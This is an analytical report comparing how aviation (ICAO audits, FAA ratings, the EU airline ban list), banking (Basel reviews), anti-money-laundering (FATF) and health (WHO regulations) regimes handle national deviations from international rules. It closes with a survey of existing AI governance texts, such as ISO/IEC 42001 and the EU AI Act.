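In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. American investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had not managed their fuel or declared an emergency, but also found that poor traffic management by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed. *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight* (Blumenkron, 2009) describes the US programme for rating foreign regulators as a response to the crash. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) reports that two thirds of the first authorities assessed were not meeting their oversight duties under the Chicago Convention. The FAA began to publish its ratings in 1994.

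ICAO started with voluntary assessments and kept the results confidential so that states would trust its auditors. When the Assembly debated the present programme in 1998, 53 African states said audit findings were meant to be confidential, while 41 mostly European states wanted more of them released. The Assembly chose greater openness, on condition that governments use the results only for safety.

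Disclosure then widened in stages. ICAO put summaries on a website for governments in 2002, and in 2004 the Assembly gave every government access to the full reports. The public still saw very little. *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that in November 2004 the Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to name 36 states that had made little progress.

In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should let ICAO publish their audit results by 23 March 2008, and that ICAO would name any state that refused. By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 members had consented. Five days after the deadline, ICAO named the last six that had not: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. By mid-July every audited state had agreed. ICAO had threatened these governments only with publicity, so this is fairly good evidence that publicity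 can get a government to act, though consenting to a published chart is much easier than hiring inspectors.

Blumenkron credits openness with more than this, calling it a "quasi-enforcement" power. In 2006, 26 states had not been audited by ICAO, had submitted no corrective plan, or had not had a follow-up visit. By July 2008 the number had fallen to nine, although two of the other 17 had an audit scheduled but not yet done. Again, the change was mostly in states' willingness to cooperate.

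A larger improvement came before the public could see any results. Across 152 states, the average share of audited requirements not effectively implemented fell from 29.3% at the first audit to 13.3% at a follow-up visit by July 2004. Other governments could already read summaries, so pressure from them may have helped. The follow-up visits looked only at progress on ICAO's earlier recommendations, so the figures may overstate how much oversight improved overall. Still, some states acted without public embarrassment. China reported that it had hired 518 inspectors between 2001 and 2006, more than doubling its technical staff to 966, after ICAO recommended 500 during a follow-up visit. A government that has money and a specific recommendation may need little further pressure to act.

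In November 2006 ICAO's Council added a faster procedure for immediate dangers, which ICAO calls significant safety concerns. Such a concern arises when the holder of a certificate or approval, such as an airline, falls short of both national requirements and ICAO's Standards, creating an imminent risk. The auditors describe the problem before they leave. ICAO formally notifies the state within 15 days and sets a deadline for correcting the problem. If the state misses the deadline, ICAO reports to the Council and warns all other governments. In April 2008 six states had unresolved concerns, but the public could not find out which ones. ICAO has since begun to publicly red-flag concerns that a state does not deal with quickly, and states accept this when they sign the audit memorandum.

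### The US rating and the European list

The US rating and the EU's list of banned airlines restrict flights in different ways, while ICAO's flag does not itself stop any aircraft from flying.

The FAA rates a country if its airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or take part in code-sharing, in which a US airline sells seats on a partner's flight under its own flight number. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), inspectors judge the national authority against ICAO's standards, using a checklist based on the eight critical elements. They can rely on other trustworthy information instead of a visit. Category 1 means the authority meets the standards, and Category 2 means it does not. A country is placed in Category 2 for even one serious deficiency, such as inadequate laws, too few experts, or poor records of how the authority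 supervises airlines.

The FAA gives the authority its findings in writing and holds a final discussion with it at least 15 days later. If the authority has not corrected the problems after that discussion, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. The country's airlines may keep their existing US flights, under closer FAA surveillance, but cannot add or change services, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Their flights also can no longer carry the codes of US partner airlines. An airline with no US flights cannot start any, unless it hires an aircraft and crew from a properly supervised carrier. To return to Category 1, the country has to satisfy the FAA that its authority meets the standards.

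The rating therefore penalizes a well-run airline for its regulator's faults. This seems unfair, but it gives a country's most influential carriers a reason to lobby for a better authority. The rating has much less effect on a country whose airlines have no plans to expand in the United States. After Curaçao had spent ten years in Category 2, the Curaçao Chronicle reported that a change in FAA policy would make no difference to the island.

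The FAA (2022) defended the programme by pointing out that 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, compared with about a third of those it first assessed. This comparison overstates the improvement because, since 2013, the FAA has removed countries from the list after four years without US flights, code-sharing or significant contact between the two authorities. A Category 2 country that gives up on the American market therefore disappears from the figures without improving.

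The EU's system begins with checks on foreign aircraft, which European inspectors have boarded during stops since 1996 to see whether they meet ICAO's Standards. A regulation of December 2005 created a common list of airlines that may not fly to the EU, and by July 2008 the list covered 156 airlines from 13 countries. The EU judges each case on its merits, but if it does not trust an authority, it can ban every airline that authority has certified. An airline comes off the list when the European Commission accepts evidence that the airline or its regulator has corrected the deficiencies. The EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and lifted the bans in stages. The national carrier, Garuda, came off the list in 2009 and the last of the others in 2018. Removing airlines individually is fairer to good ones, though a government may feel less pressure once its largest carrier is flying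 to Europe again.

| | ICAO's public flag | US rating | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | How a state handles an immediate danger | The national authority | Individual airlines, or all those under one authority |
| Direct effect | A warning to governments and the public | No new or changed US services | No flights to the EU |
| How it ends | ICAO verifies the correction | The FAA finds that the authority meets ICAO's standards | The Commission accepts the evidence |

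### Thailand after the 2015 audit

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found a significant safety concern in the way its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. Other governments learned of the concern before the public did, and in March Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its red flag on 18 June, and the FAA put Thailand in Category 2 on 1 December. The EU considered the case that month but banned no Thai airline, so a red flag does not automatically lead to every other sanction.

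Thailand replaced the department with a new civil aviation authority in October 2015. With help from British specialists, the new authority recertified the country's international airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, a little over two years after publishing it. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

Thailand came under several kinds of pressure within a few months, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But Japan and South Korea acted on ICAO's notice to governments, before ICAO flagged Thailand publicly, so lost routes probably mattered to Thailand's government before publicity did. The British specialists helped the government carry out a reform it already had strong reasons to want.

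The US rating may have taken longer to regain partly because bringing a whole authority up to standard is a bigger job than correcting one immediate danger. Thailand may also have had less commercial reason to hurry. Thai Airways had ended its last US route in October 2015, shortly before the downgrade, so Category 2 cost it a future opportunity but no existing business, whereas restrictions in Japan and South Korea hurt Thai airlines in markets they were already serving and trying to expand.

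### Mexico's repeated findings

The US market matters far more to Mexican airlines. The FAA first downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating four months later. It downgraded Mexico again in May 2021, which blocked Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States, while American airlines could still add flights between the two countries. Mexico regained Category 1 more than two years later, in September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023). The FAA completed another assessment on 14 August 2026, according to unomasuno's *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1*, which also describes the 2021 block on new routes.

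The 2026 US assessment of Mexico's air safety produced 21 findings. Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating for now and expects a final ruling in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). If Mexico has not fixed the problems by December, its airlines could again lose the right to add US flights, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). American auditors are due back on 16–18 December.

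Mexico's transport ministry admitted in El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) that all three US audits over 15 years had found too little money, too few technical staff, outdated training for inspectors and outdated law. Tania Carro, the undersecretary responsible, said that the latest findings were "the same" as last time.

The government responded quickly to the threat of losing routes. In early September 2026 it was proposing to cut the regulator's budget for 2027. *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (Na'a, 2026) reports that by 20 October it was promising a larger budget and 100 more staff to protect the rating. But Mexico had regained its rating twice before and allowed the same weaknesses to return or persist. The most likely explanation is that the government pays for oversight while its airlines' routes are at risk and loses interest afterwards.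 Traffic may also have grown faster than the number of inspectors, but that would not explain why the law was still out of date.

A country that regains Category 1 can keep it. India lost the rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, about half the time Mexico took after its 2021 downgrade. India still held the rating when the FAA began a new review on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026). Air India was then the only Indian airline flying directly to the United States, so even a country with few carriers on US routes may want to protect its rating.

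### Nigeria's jump to 91.45%

Nigeria's score rose by more than 21 points without any reported loss of routes. It scored 70.12% in ICAO's 2023 audit and 91.45% after a validation mission on 15–22 April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. If the same number of questions applied both times, Nigeria corrected about 71% of its failures in less than three years:

(91.45 − 70.12) ÷ (100 − 70.12) = 0.71

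That is a lot of work. But a validation mission can't lower a score, so the new figure would not reflect any practices Nigeria has let lapse since 2023. Only another full audit could show whether Nigeria's overall oversight improved by that much.

Logistafrica attributes the rise to an analysis of the root causes of each failing, followed by corrective plans that ICAO had approved. This explains how the authority raised its score, but not why the government made it a priority. The government may have wanted a high score to announce, or it may have been embarrassed by the 2023 result, which Logistafrica describes as below global benchmarks. Outside help may also have mattered, but the article doesn't mention any. The case suggests that a state can improve its score a great deal without losing routes first, as long as someone in government wants the result and can pay for it.

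In Thailand and Mexico, lost or threatened routes seem to have been the strongest motive to act. In Nigeria, the score itself may have been enough. These three cases attracted attention because something dramatic happened, so we can learn little from them about states that received a poor score and did nothing.

### Do powerful states judge weaker ones?

The most serious objection is that the United States and the EU decide who may enter the world's richest markets, while small countries have no comparable power over them. ICAO audits the United States as well, but Honduras could do little if it disliked the result. Blumenkron also cites a claim that, before the FAA's programme began, American airlines had complained about foreign competitors that saved money through inadequate safety rules. If so, the programme served a commercial interest from the start. That is a reason to check its ratings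 against somebody else's results, though it doesn't make them wrong, since cutting costs through poor safety is a real problem.

Blumenkron compared the FAA's June 2008 ratings with the results of ICAO's first audits and follow-up visits. Each percentage is the share of audited requirements that a state had not effectively implemented, so lower is better.

| State | US rating, June 2008 | First ICAO audit | ICAO follow-up |
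|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Category 2 | 35.55% | 0.00% |
| Uruguay | Category 2 | 13.45% | 8.23% |
| Honduras | Category 2 | 57.36% | 11.80% |
| Ecuador | Category 1 | 16.23% | 5.26% |
| Venezuela | Category 1 | 60.68% | 11.73% |
| Portugal | Category 1 | 27.89% | 16.93% |
| Hungary | Category 1 | 41.53% | 23.73% |

The ratings fit these figures poorly. Paraguay had apparently corrected everything ICAO had asked about, yet remained in Category 2, while Hungary was in Category 1 with nearly a quarter of the requirements still unmet. Blumenkron concludes that politics and economics influence the ratings, and regards ICAO as the more objective judge.

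The comparison has weaknesses. ICAO's follow-up visits took place between 2001 and 2004, so some of the results were nearly seven years old by June 2008. The visits covered progress on earlier recommendations, whereas the FAA assesses the whole authority. Blumenkron writes that Ecuador and Venezuela were both in a worse state than Uruguay, but Ecuador's follow-up figure was better than Uruguay's. The table shows that two assessors who used the same standards could reach very different conclusions, but not that the FAA was biased.

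According to the air lawyer Paul Dempsey, whose account Blumenkron repeats, the FAA failed Venezuela in 1995 and did not return for years, although ICAO's teams had twice found improvements. Meanwhile, American airlines came to dominate the route. In January 2006 Venezuela threatened to stop US carriers' flights, and the FAA reassessed the country and passed it. Perhaps Venezuela had deserved a better rating for some time but had to make a threat before the FAA would reassess it. A small country without many American flights to threaten could have waited much longer. Blumenkron also repeats a rumour that Ecuador won its upgrade by threatening American oil contracts, but nobody had put that in print, and it deserves little weight.

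The FAA replies that it applies ICAO's minimum standards rather than American regulations. It has also downgraded Israel, a rich ally, whose airlines could not establish new US services while the country was in Category 2, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1*. This weakens the charge that the FAA judges only poor or unfriendly countries, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the US sets a penalty from which its own airlines may profit. In Mexico, Garmendia (2026), in *La nueva auditoría de la FAA a la AFAC*, accepts that air safety is not negotiable but objects to using the regulator's failings to harm the country.

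The EU can say that it judges each case on its merits, and European governments also gave legal grounds for sanctions. In 2004 France's representative on ICAO's Council pointed out that states need not recognise certificates that fall below ICAO's minimum, and that France had already acted against individual operators. But the EU's regulation also lets it ban airlines that breach relevant European law, which can be stricter than ICAO's Standards. Blumenkron thinks this may conflict with the treaty's rule on mutual recognition, unless the EU applies the same requirement to every airline that flies there.

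ICAO's 2001 model clause for air service agreements offers states a way to raise safety concerns before they impose restrictions. Either government can demand consultations, which must take place within 30 days. If one side finds that the other does not meet ICAO's standards, it must explain what needs to change and agree a deadline. A government may suspend an airline immediately only when safety urgently requires it, and must lift the suspension once the reason for it has gone. The clause would make sanctions more predictable, although a government with a large market would still have more bargaining power than one with a small market.

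### Candour and capacity

Publicity also gives governments a reason to be less open with auditors. Before the 2006 agreement, Latin American states asked ICAO to watch for misuse of published results, and African states wanted only governments to see the reports. Canada's transport minister, Lawrence Cannon, acknowledged that most governments had been reluctant because scrutiny brings challenges from outside, but he argued that it was essential for improving safety.

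ICAO responded partly by letting states add their own comments. In the autumn of 2006, 16 states, including China and Switzerland, used these to describe what they had changed since their audits. ICAO also warned readers that the published graphs reflected progress on past recommendations and were not a full assessment of a state. The warning was sensible, but such warnings have limited effect when readers also see a percentage given to two decimal places.

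Nobody has measured how much less candid states became with ICAO when it published audit results. Auditors can ask for records and interview inspectors, so audits depend less on a state's honesty than the system of notifying differences does. Publication is more likely to discourage voluntary admissions, because a foreign regulator or a newspaper can use them against the state.

Poor countries have a different complaint, that pressure doesn't help when they can't afford inspectors. ICAO's report to the 2004 Assembly supports this. About a quarter of audited states had not made the expected progress, which ICAO attributed mainly to a lack of resources and in only a few cases to a lack of political will. Rosenkrans found that several aviation authorities knew what to fix but were waiting for a legislature or ministry to pass a law, approve staff or release money. In such a country, a sanction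 on its airlines may persuade the finance minister when the aviation authority could not, but if the money doesn't exist, the sanction only makes the country poorer.

ICAO says its audits are mainly meant to identify where it can help. In the 2000s it supported regional organisations through which several states could share inspectors, and it offered technical assistance with corrective plans. In its 2024 proposal, the FAA offered to help a downgraded authority draw up a plan if asked. It also proposed marking a Category 1 country with an asterisk as soon as it notified the country of a reassessment. This would warn travellers early, but it could also damage the country's reputation before the FAA had established that anything was wrong.

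### Why security audits stay secret

ICAO also audits aviation security, which covers protection against bombs, hijackings and other attacks. It set up that programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and keeps the results from the public on the grounds that information about gaps could help "bad actors" to plan an attack. This is a good reason, because a state that published that it does not screen a certain type of cargo would tell attackers where to put a bomb. Publishing that it licenses pilots after too few flying hours would not help attackers in a comparable way.

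The same argument applies to filed differences. When a state discloses a gap in its security, foreign crews and regulators can adjust to it, but so can attackers. Governments still need to know about these gaps, because a bomb loaded in one country can explode over another. It therefore makes sense to inform other governments and withhold the details from everyone else.

Security audits lack most of the outside checks that safety audits now have, because their results are secret. Researchers cannot see whether states' security results improve, or compare ICAO's findings with another assessor's, as Blumenkron did for safety. Airlines and insurers can't respond to the results either. A government that performs badly faces pressure only from other governments, some of which may prefer to stay quiet for diplomatic reasons.

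For foreign airports with flights to the United States, US law offers a compromise between publishing audit results and keeping them secret. If American officials find an airport's security inadequate, the government can warn travellers about that airport by name without describing the weakness. Attackers still learn that a weakness exists, but they learn less than they would from a full report.

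Governments can also stretch the security argument to cover information that would mainly embarrass them. El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Mexico's aviation regulator sealed its records of the US safety audits, including its correspondence with the FAA, for five years on grounds of national security. Some of those records may contain sensitive details, but a terrorist would gain very little from learning that Mexico has too few inspectors and an outdated aviation law. The transport ministry admitted both problems less than three months later.

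## How banking, money-laundering and health rules treat deviation

In aviation, each state judges for itself how serious its differences are. Governments made other choices for banking, money laundering and disease control.

### Banking: grading a deviation by its effect

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions that hold about 90% of the world's banking assets. Its best-known standards set how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. The Committee's decisions "have no legal force" (Basel Committee, 2025), but members commit to writing them into national law. That is a weaker legal basis than the Chicago Convention, yet Basel members examine each other's deviations more closely than ICAO examines filed differences.

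Members of the Basel Committee have reviewed one another's banking rules since 2012, and each review takes about a year. The Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps. The jurisdiction under review first compares its own rules with the Basel text. Regulators from other members then go through the standard line by line. One assessor flags everything that is not clearly compliant, and a second removes items where different wording leads to the same result. The government can change its rules and get credit for doing so until an agreed cut-off date. The Committee then approves the report without the assessed member taking part.

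The assessors ask how much each deviation matters for financial stability and for fair competition between international banks. Where they can measure the effect, they use data from a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the relevant assets. For capital rules, the central figure is

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk weights make a bank hold more capital against riskier assets. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under its national rules has a capital ratio of 10%. If Basel's weights would raise those assets to €110 billion, the bank's Basel ratio is 9.1%, and the national rules overstate it by 0.9 percentage points.

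Deviations can also interact. Basel's "output floor" stops a bank's own risk models from cutting its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. Suppose the models give 80 and the national version of the formulas gives 100. The floor is then 72.5, which has no effect because it is below 80. Correcting one lax national rule might raise the 100 to 106 and the floor to 76.9, which is still too low to matter. Correcting only a second rule, which also adds 6, would have no effect either. Correcting both raises the floor to 81.2, so the bank needs more capital. For the overall grade, assessors therefore calculate the effect of removing all the deviations at once, whereas aviation doesn't require anyone to work out the combined effect of several differences.

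Some deviations, such as a weak rule on how banks govern their internal models, have no effect that assessors can measure. Assessors judge these by how many banks are affected, how much of the provision is missing, and what the deviation could do to risk management. This judgement can lower a preliminary grade but cannot raise it. Assessors also consider whether a deviation that is harmless now could become important within three years.

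The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant, which correspond to no effect, limited effect, significant effect and severe effect. Each part of a standard gets a grade, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above that of the worst part. Until October 2025, the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee said it changed the name to make the order of the grades clearer, though the new name is also milder.

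Stricter national rules count as compliant, but they can't compensate for weaker rules elsewhere. Assessors record a government's reasons for deviating, but those reasons don't affect the grade. A government can therefore call its rule "more exacting", as states can in aviation's category A, but the label won't help its grade unless the assessors agree.

A jurisdiction that has not published final rules by a set date is also graded non-compliant by default, and the Basel Committee shows that grade on its website. For the latest revisions to risk weights, the date is 1 January 2028. Delay is common. The Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* reports that the revised credit-risk rules are in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the revised market-risk rules in nearly 40%. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that American regulators had proposed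 their version without a deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare. The default grade at least gives regulators a deadline for finishing the rules.

The main gap in these reviews is enforcement. Assessors compare the text of a country's rules with the international standard but do not check whether supervisors apply them, so a country with weak enforcement could still get the top grade. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine enforcement in separate assessments.

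### What a bad grade changed in the EU

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its grades for the capital rules of the EU and the United States in two reports, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*.

| Grade | EU (14 components) | United States (13 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
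| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The EU got a worse overall grade than the United States because of how much its two failures mattered. An aviation-style percentage would have hidden this difference. If the top two grades count as satisfactory, the EU scores 12 out of 14 (86%) and the United States 11 out of 13 (85%).

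The more serious failure concerned derivatives, contracts that companies can use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. If a bank's customer becomes less creditworthy, the contract loses value for the bank. Basel requires banks to hold capital against this risk, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. The EU exempted many contracts with public bodies and non-financial companies from the requirement. The other failing component covered banks' use of their own models to measure credit risk. The EU's rules were too lenient on lending to governments and businesses. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis by a Brussels think tank, explains that EU lawmakers adjusted both sets of rules to make it easier for governments and companies to borrow.

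Bruegel considered the process rigorous, but its account gives two reasons for caution. The first is that five of the seven regulators who served under the Swiss leader of the US assessment came from the European Commission or EU countries, so competitors were grading each other. The Committee publishes the assessors' names, which helps readers look for bias. The second is that the assessors graded a draft of the EU's definition of capital materially non-compliant in 2012 but graded the final version largely compliant, apparently because EU negotiators persuaded them that the effect was smaller than they had thought. The negotiators may have been right. But when a grade depends on materiality, a government can seek a better one by arguing that a deviation has little effect, even if it can't deny the deviation.

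The European Commission reacted fairly calmly to the 2014 result, but leaders of the European Parliament's main groups attacked the Committee as "working without legitimacy and without any transparency". The EU kept the derivatives exemption, and almost four years later *Staying alive*, in Risk.net, called it "the deviation that will not die". The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that had long criticised the exemption, estimated that keeping it could save banks €18.2 billion in capital, according to *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn*. The same study estimated that EU banks would have needed €135.1 billion more capital to comply with the Basel III reforms in full. The exemption also survived the next round of legislation. In December 2025 the consultancy Iason (2025) summarised a review of how supervisors apply it to customers outside the EU.

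Bruegel had predicted that deviating would reduce trust in EU banks and the EU's influence over future standards, and that other countries would cite the EU's example. These harms are hard to measure, and EU lawmakers evidently considered them too small or too distant to outweigh €18.2 billion.

EU officials did use the grade as an argument. In *Strong rules, strong banks*, a post on the European Central Bank (ECB) supervision blog, Campa, de Guindos and Enria (2022) reminded lawmakers of it and warned that the Committee might give the EU its lowest grade if every deviation then under discussion became law. Campa headed the European Banking Authority at the time, and de Guindos and Enria held senior posts at the ECB. The ECB has also sorted EU capital rules into those that Basel prescribes, those that are stricter and those that are laxer, and measured their combined effect on the capital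 that large banks need, an estimate investors did not have in 2014.

Other members may have responded more to the reviews. Bruegel lists seven jurisdictions, including China, Brazil and Japan, that had received the top grade by December 2014. The Committee said then that many members had amended their rules because of its findings. Some governments probably earned the top grade by correcting their rules before the cut-off date. Governments seem easier to persuade when fixing a rule can still improve their grade than when they would have to reopen a political bargain afterwards.

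Like ICAO's grades, the Basel Committee's get old. The Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* lists only two follow-ups on the EU's capital rules since 2014, in 2016 and 2017, and the EU wrote both itself. The *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* puts the EU's next grade for risk-weight rules in the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the last.

### Money laundering: rating law and practice separately

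The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, checks countries' practices as well as their laws. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations, which cover subjects like how banks identify their customers and how police trace criminal money. The FATF has no register where a government can declare that it will depart from a recommendation.

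Evaluators, mostly officials from other countries, give each government two sets of ratings. "Technical compliance" covers the laws and institutions that each Recommendation requires. "Effectiveness" is rated from high to low on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds. A government has to support its case for effectiveness with statistics, case files and interviews during the evaluators' visit.

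Countries score much higher for having rules than for applying them effectively. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012. While 52% of countries had the necessary rules for identifying the real owners of companies, only 9% were effective at doing so.

Part of this gap comes from how the FATF updates its ratings. A government that passes a missing law can have its technical rating raised between evaluations, but its effectiveness rating usually stays the same until the next full evaluation. Aviation's validation missions cause a similar distortion. Still, timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 52% and 9%, and governments also improve their rules faster than their enforcement in ICAO's figures.

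The FATF publishes two lists of jurisdictions with weak controls against money laundering. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to correct their failings under closer monitoring. The FATF calls on other governments to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, countermeasures to those on the "black list". Banks use both lists to decide which customers need costly checks, although neither list is itself a legal sanction.

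South Africa shows why the separate ratings matter. It corrected most of the failings in its laws within about a year of its 2021 evaluation, but needed almost three more years to show results. The evaluation had found serious shortcomings on half of the 40 Recommendations and put none of the 11 outcomes in the top two grades. Parliament passed two amending laws in late 2022, but the FATF still grey-listed the country in February 2023, with 22 actions to complete, many of which required evidence of investigations, prosecutions and inspections. South Africa came off the list in October 2025, after a visit to verify the changes.

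Economists disagree about whether listing drives away capital. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper covering 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on cross-border banking. The studies cover different lists and different flows, so both could be right. Listed countries also tend to have other problems that put off investors, and the 7.6% estimate may include some of the effect of those problems despite statistical controls.

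The effect on legislation is clearer. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, and attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. However, the new laws may change little in practice if nobody investigates the crime.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international rules requiring them to check who those clients are. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of these firms around the world, asking for companies whose owners nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Outside pressure may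 have changed practice as well as law in the havens, since earlier blacklists had mostly targeted small financial centres and the rich countries that wrote the rules had faced less pressure.

The FATF has tried to make listing fairer. Since 2024 it has given priority to countries with larger financial sectors, and it puts the poorest countries under review only if they pose a significant risk. This partly answers the complaint, also made in aviation, that sanctions don't help countries too poor to comply.

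### Health: opting out before a deadline

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to detect outbreaks, report serious ones to the World Health Organization (WHO) and maintain basic capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance. When the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, amends the regulations, the amendment binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. States that do not respond are also taken to accept ICAO's Standards, but an aviation authority can file a difference in any year.

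The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024. They created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", required each state to name an authority responsible for the regulations, and set up a committee to help states carry them out. WHO formally notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them ten months, until 19 July 2025, to opt out. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, although an earlier US administration had helped start the revision with proposals in 2022. The amendments took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025.

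Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty and would let WHO order lockdowns. The second claim is weak, because the regulations define WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. But a government doesn't need a good reason to reject an amendment. The earlier text continues to apply to it, so it keeps its rights under that text, and the regulations contain no penalty.

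States that want to opt out of only part of an amendment face more scrutiny. A reservation must be compatible with the purpose of the regulations. If at least a third of the other parties object within six months and the state refuses to withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can vote to reject it. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention has no such test. Oddly, the health rules apply the test to a state that accepts most of an amendment but not to one that rejects all of it.

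The opt-out procedure shows which text binds each state, but not whether the state can carry it out. To assess that, governments score their own capacities every year and send the results to WHO. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts review the country's self-assessment, visit, and agree scores with national officials. More than 100 countries have done so. Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared the two kinds of score and found that governments tended to rate themselves higher than the external teams did.

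Some of that difference may be unintentional, since the two questionnaires are not identical and officials may not know how their laboratories compare with those abroad. The external scores are also not fully independent, because the host government has to agree to them and can decline to invite a team. If the countries with the most to hide are the least likely to invite one, the average gap between the two scores understates the problem.

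Outside assessors can also measure the wrong things. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries' external evaluation scores didn't correlate with how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died from it early in the pandemic. Richer countries have older populations and count deaths more completely, so this doesn't prove that the scores were worthless. But a government could have earned a good score and still responded badly, perhaps because evaluators can inspect a laboratory more easily than they can predict a cabinet's decisions in a crisis.

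### The four systems compared

| | Who declares | Who checks | How they judge seriousness | What a deviation costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | The state files each difference | ICAO's auditors | The state picks a category, and the audit score weights all questions equally | Weaker licences and certificates lose automatic recognition, and other governments may restrict flights |
| **Banking** | The jurisdiction assesses its own rules first | Regulators from other members | By the effect on banks' capital, financial stability and competition | A public grade and perhaps some influence, but no sanction |
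| **Money laundering** | Nobody can register an exception | Evaluators, mostly from other countries | Separate ratings for law and effectiveness | Public listing, more checks by banks and possibly less foreign capital |
| **Health** | The state rejects or reserves by a deadline, and scores its own capacities each year | Other parties for reservations, and foreign experts if the state invites them | Reservations must fit the regulations' purpose, while rejections face no test | No formal penalty |

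## What AI rules states could deviate from today

Governments have agreed on international texts for aviation, banking, money laundering and health, so an assessor can compare national rules with them to find gaps. They have not agreed on one for AI. Anyone drafting an international AI safety standard would probably borrow from what exists now: voluntary standards, a European law, three American state laws and a set of Chinese regulations. Most of these cover how companies should manage risk, and very few limit what a model may do.

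### Voluntary standards and test methods

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary technical standards. Their main standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems, and reviews its own procedures. It can hire a certification body to confirm this, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of those bodies. Neither standard defines an unacceptable level of risk, so in principle a company could make a reckless decision, document it properly and keep its certificate.

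Several governments also run institutes that test advanced models. Britain opened the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institutes mostly test models by agreement with the developers, and they publish methods rather than rules. A state can't deviate from a test method unless a rule requires a particular result. But an international standard would need these methods, because a ban on models that help people build biological weapons means little until governments agree on how to measure that help.

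### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way.

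The European Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

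The EU has postponed another large part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that show companies how to comply. The EU needed years to turn broad duties into specifications even with a binding law, a budget and a single legal system, so an international body should expect to take at least as long.

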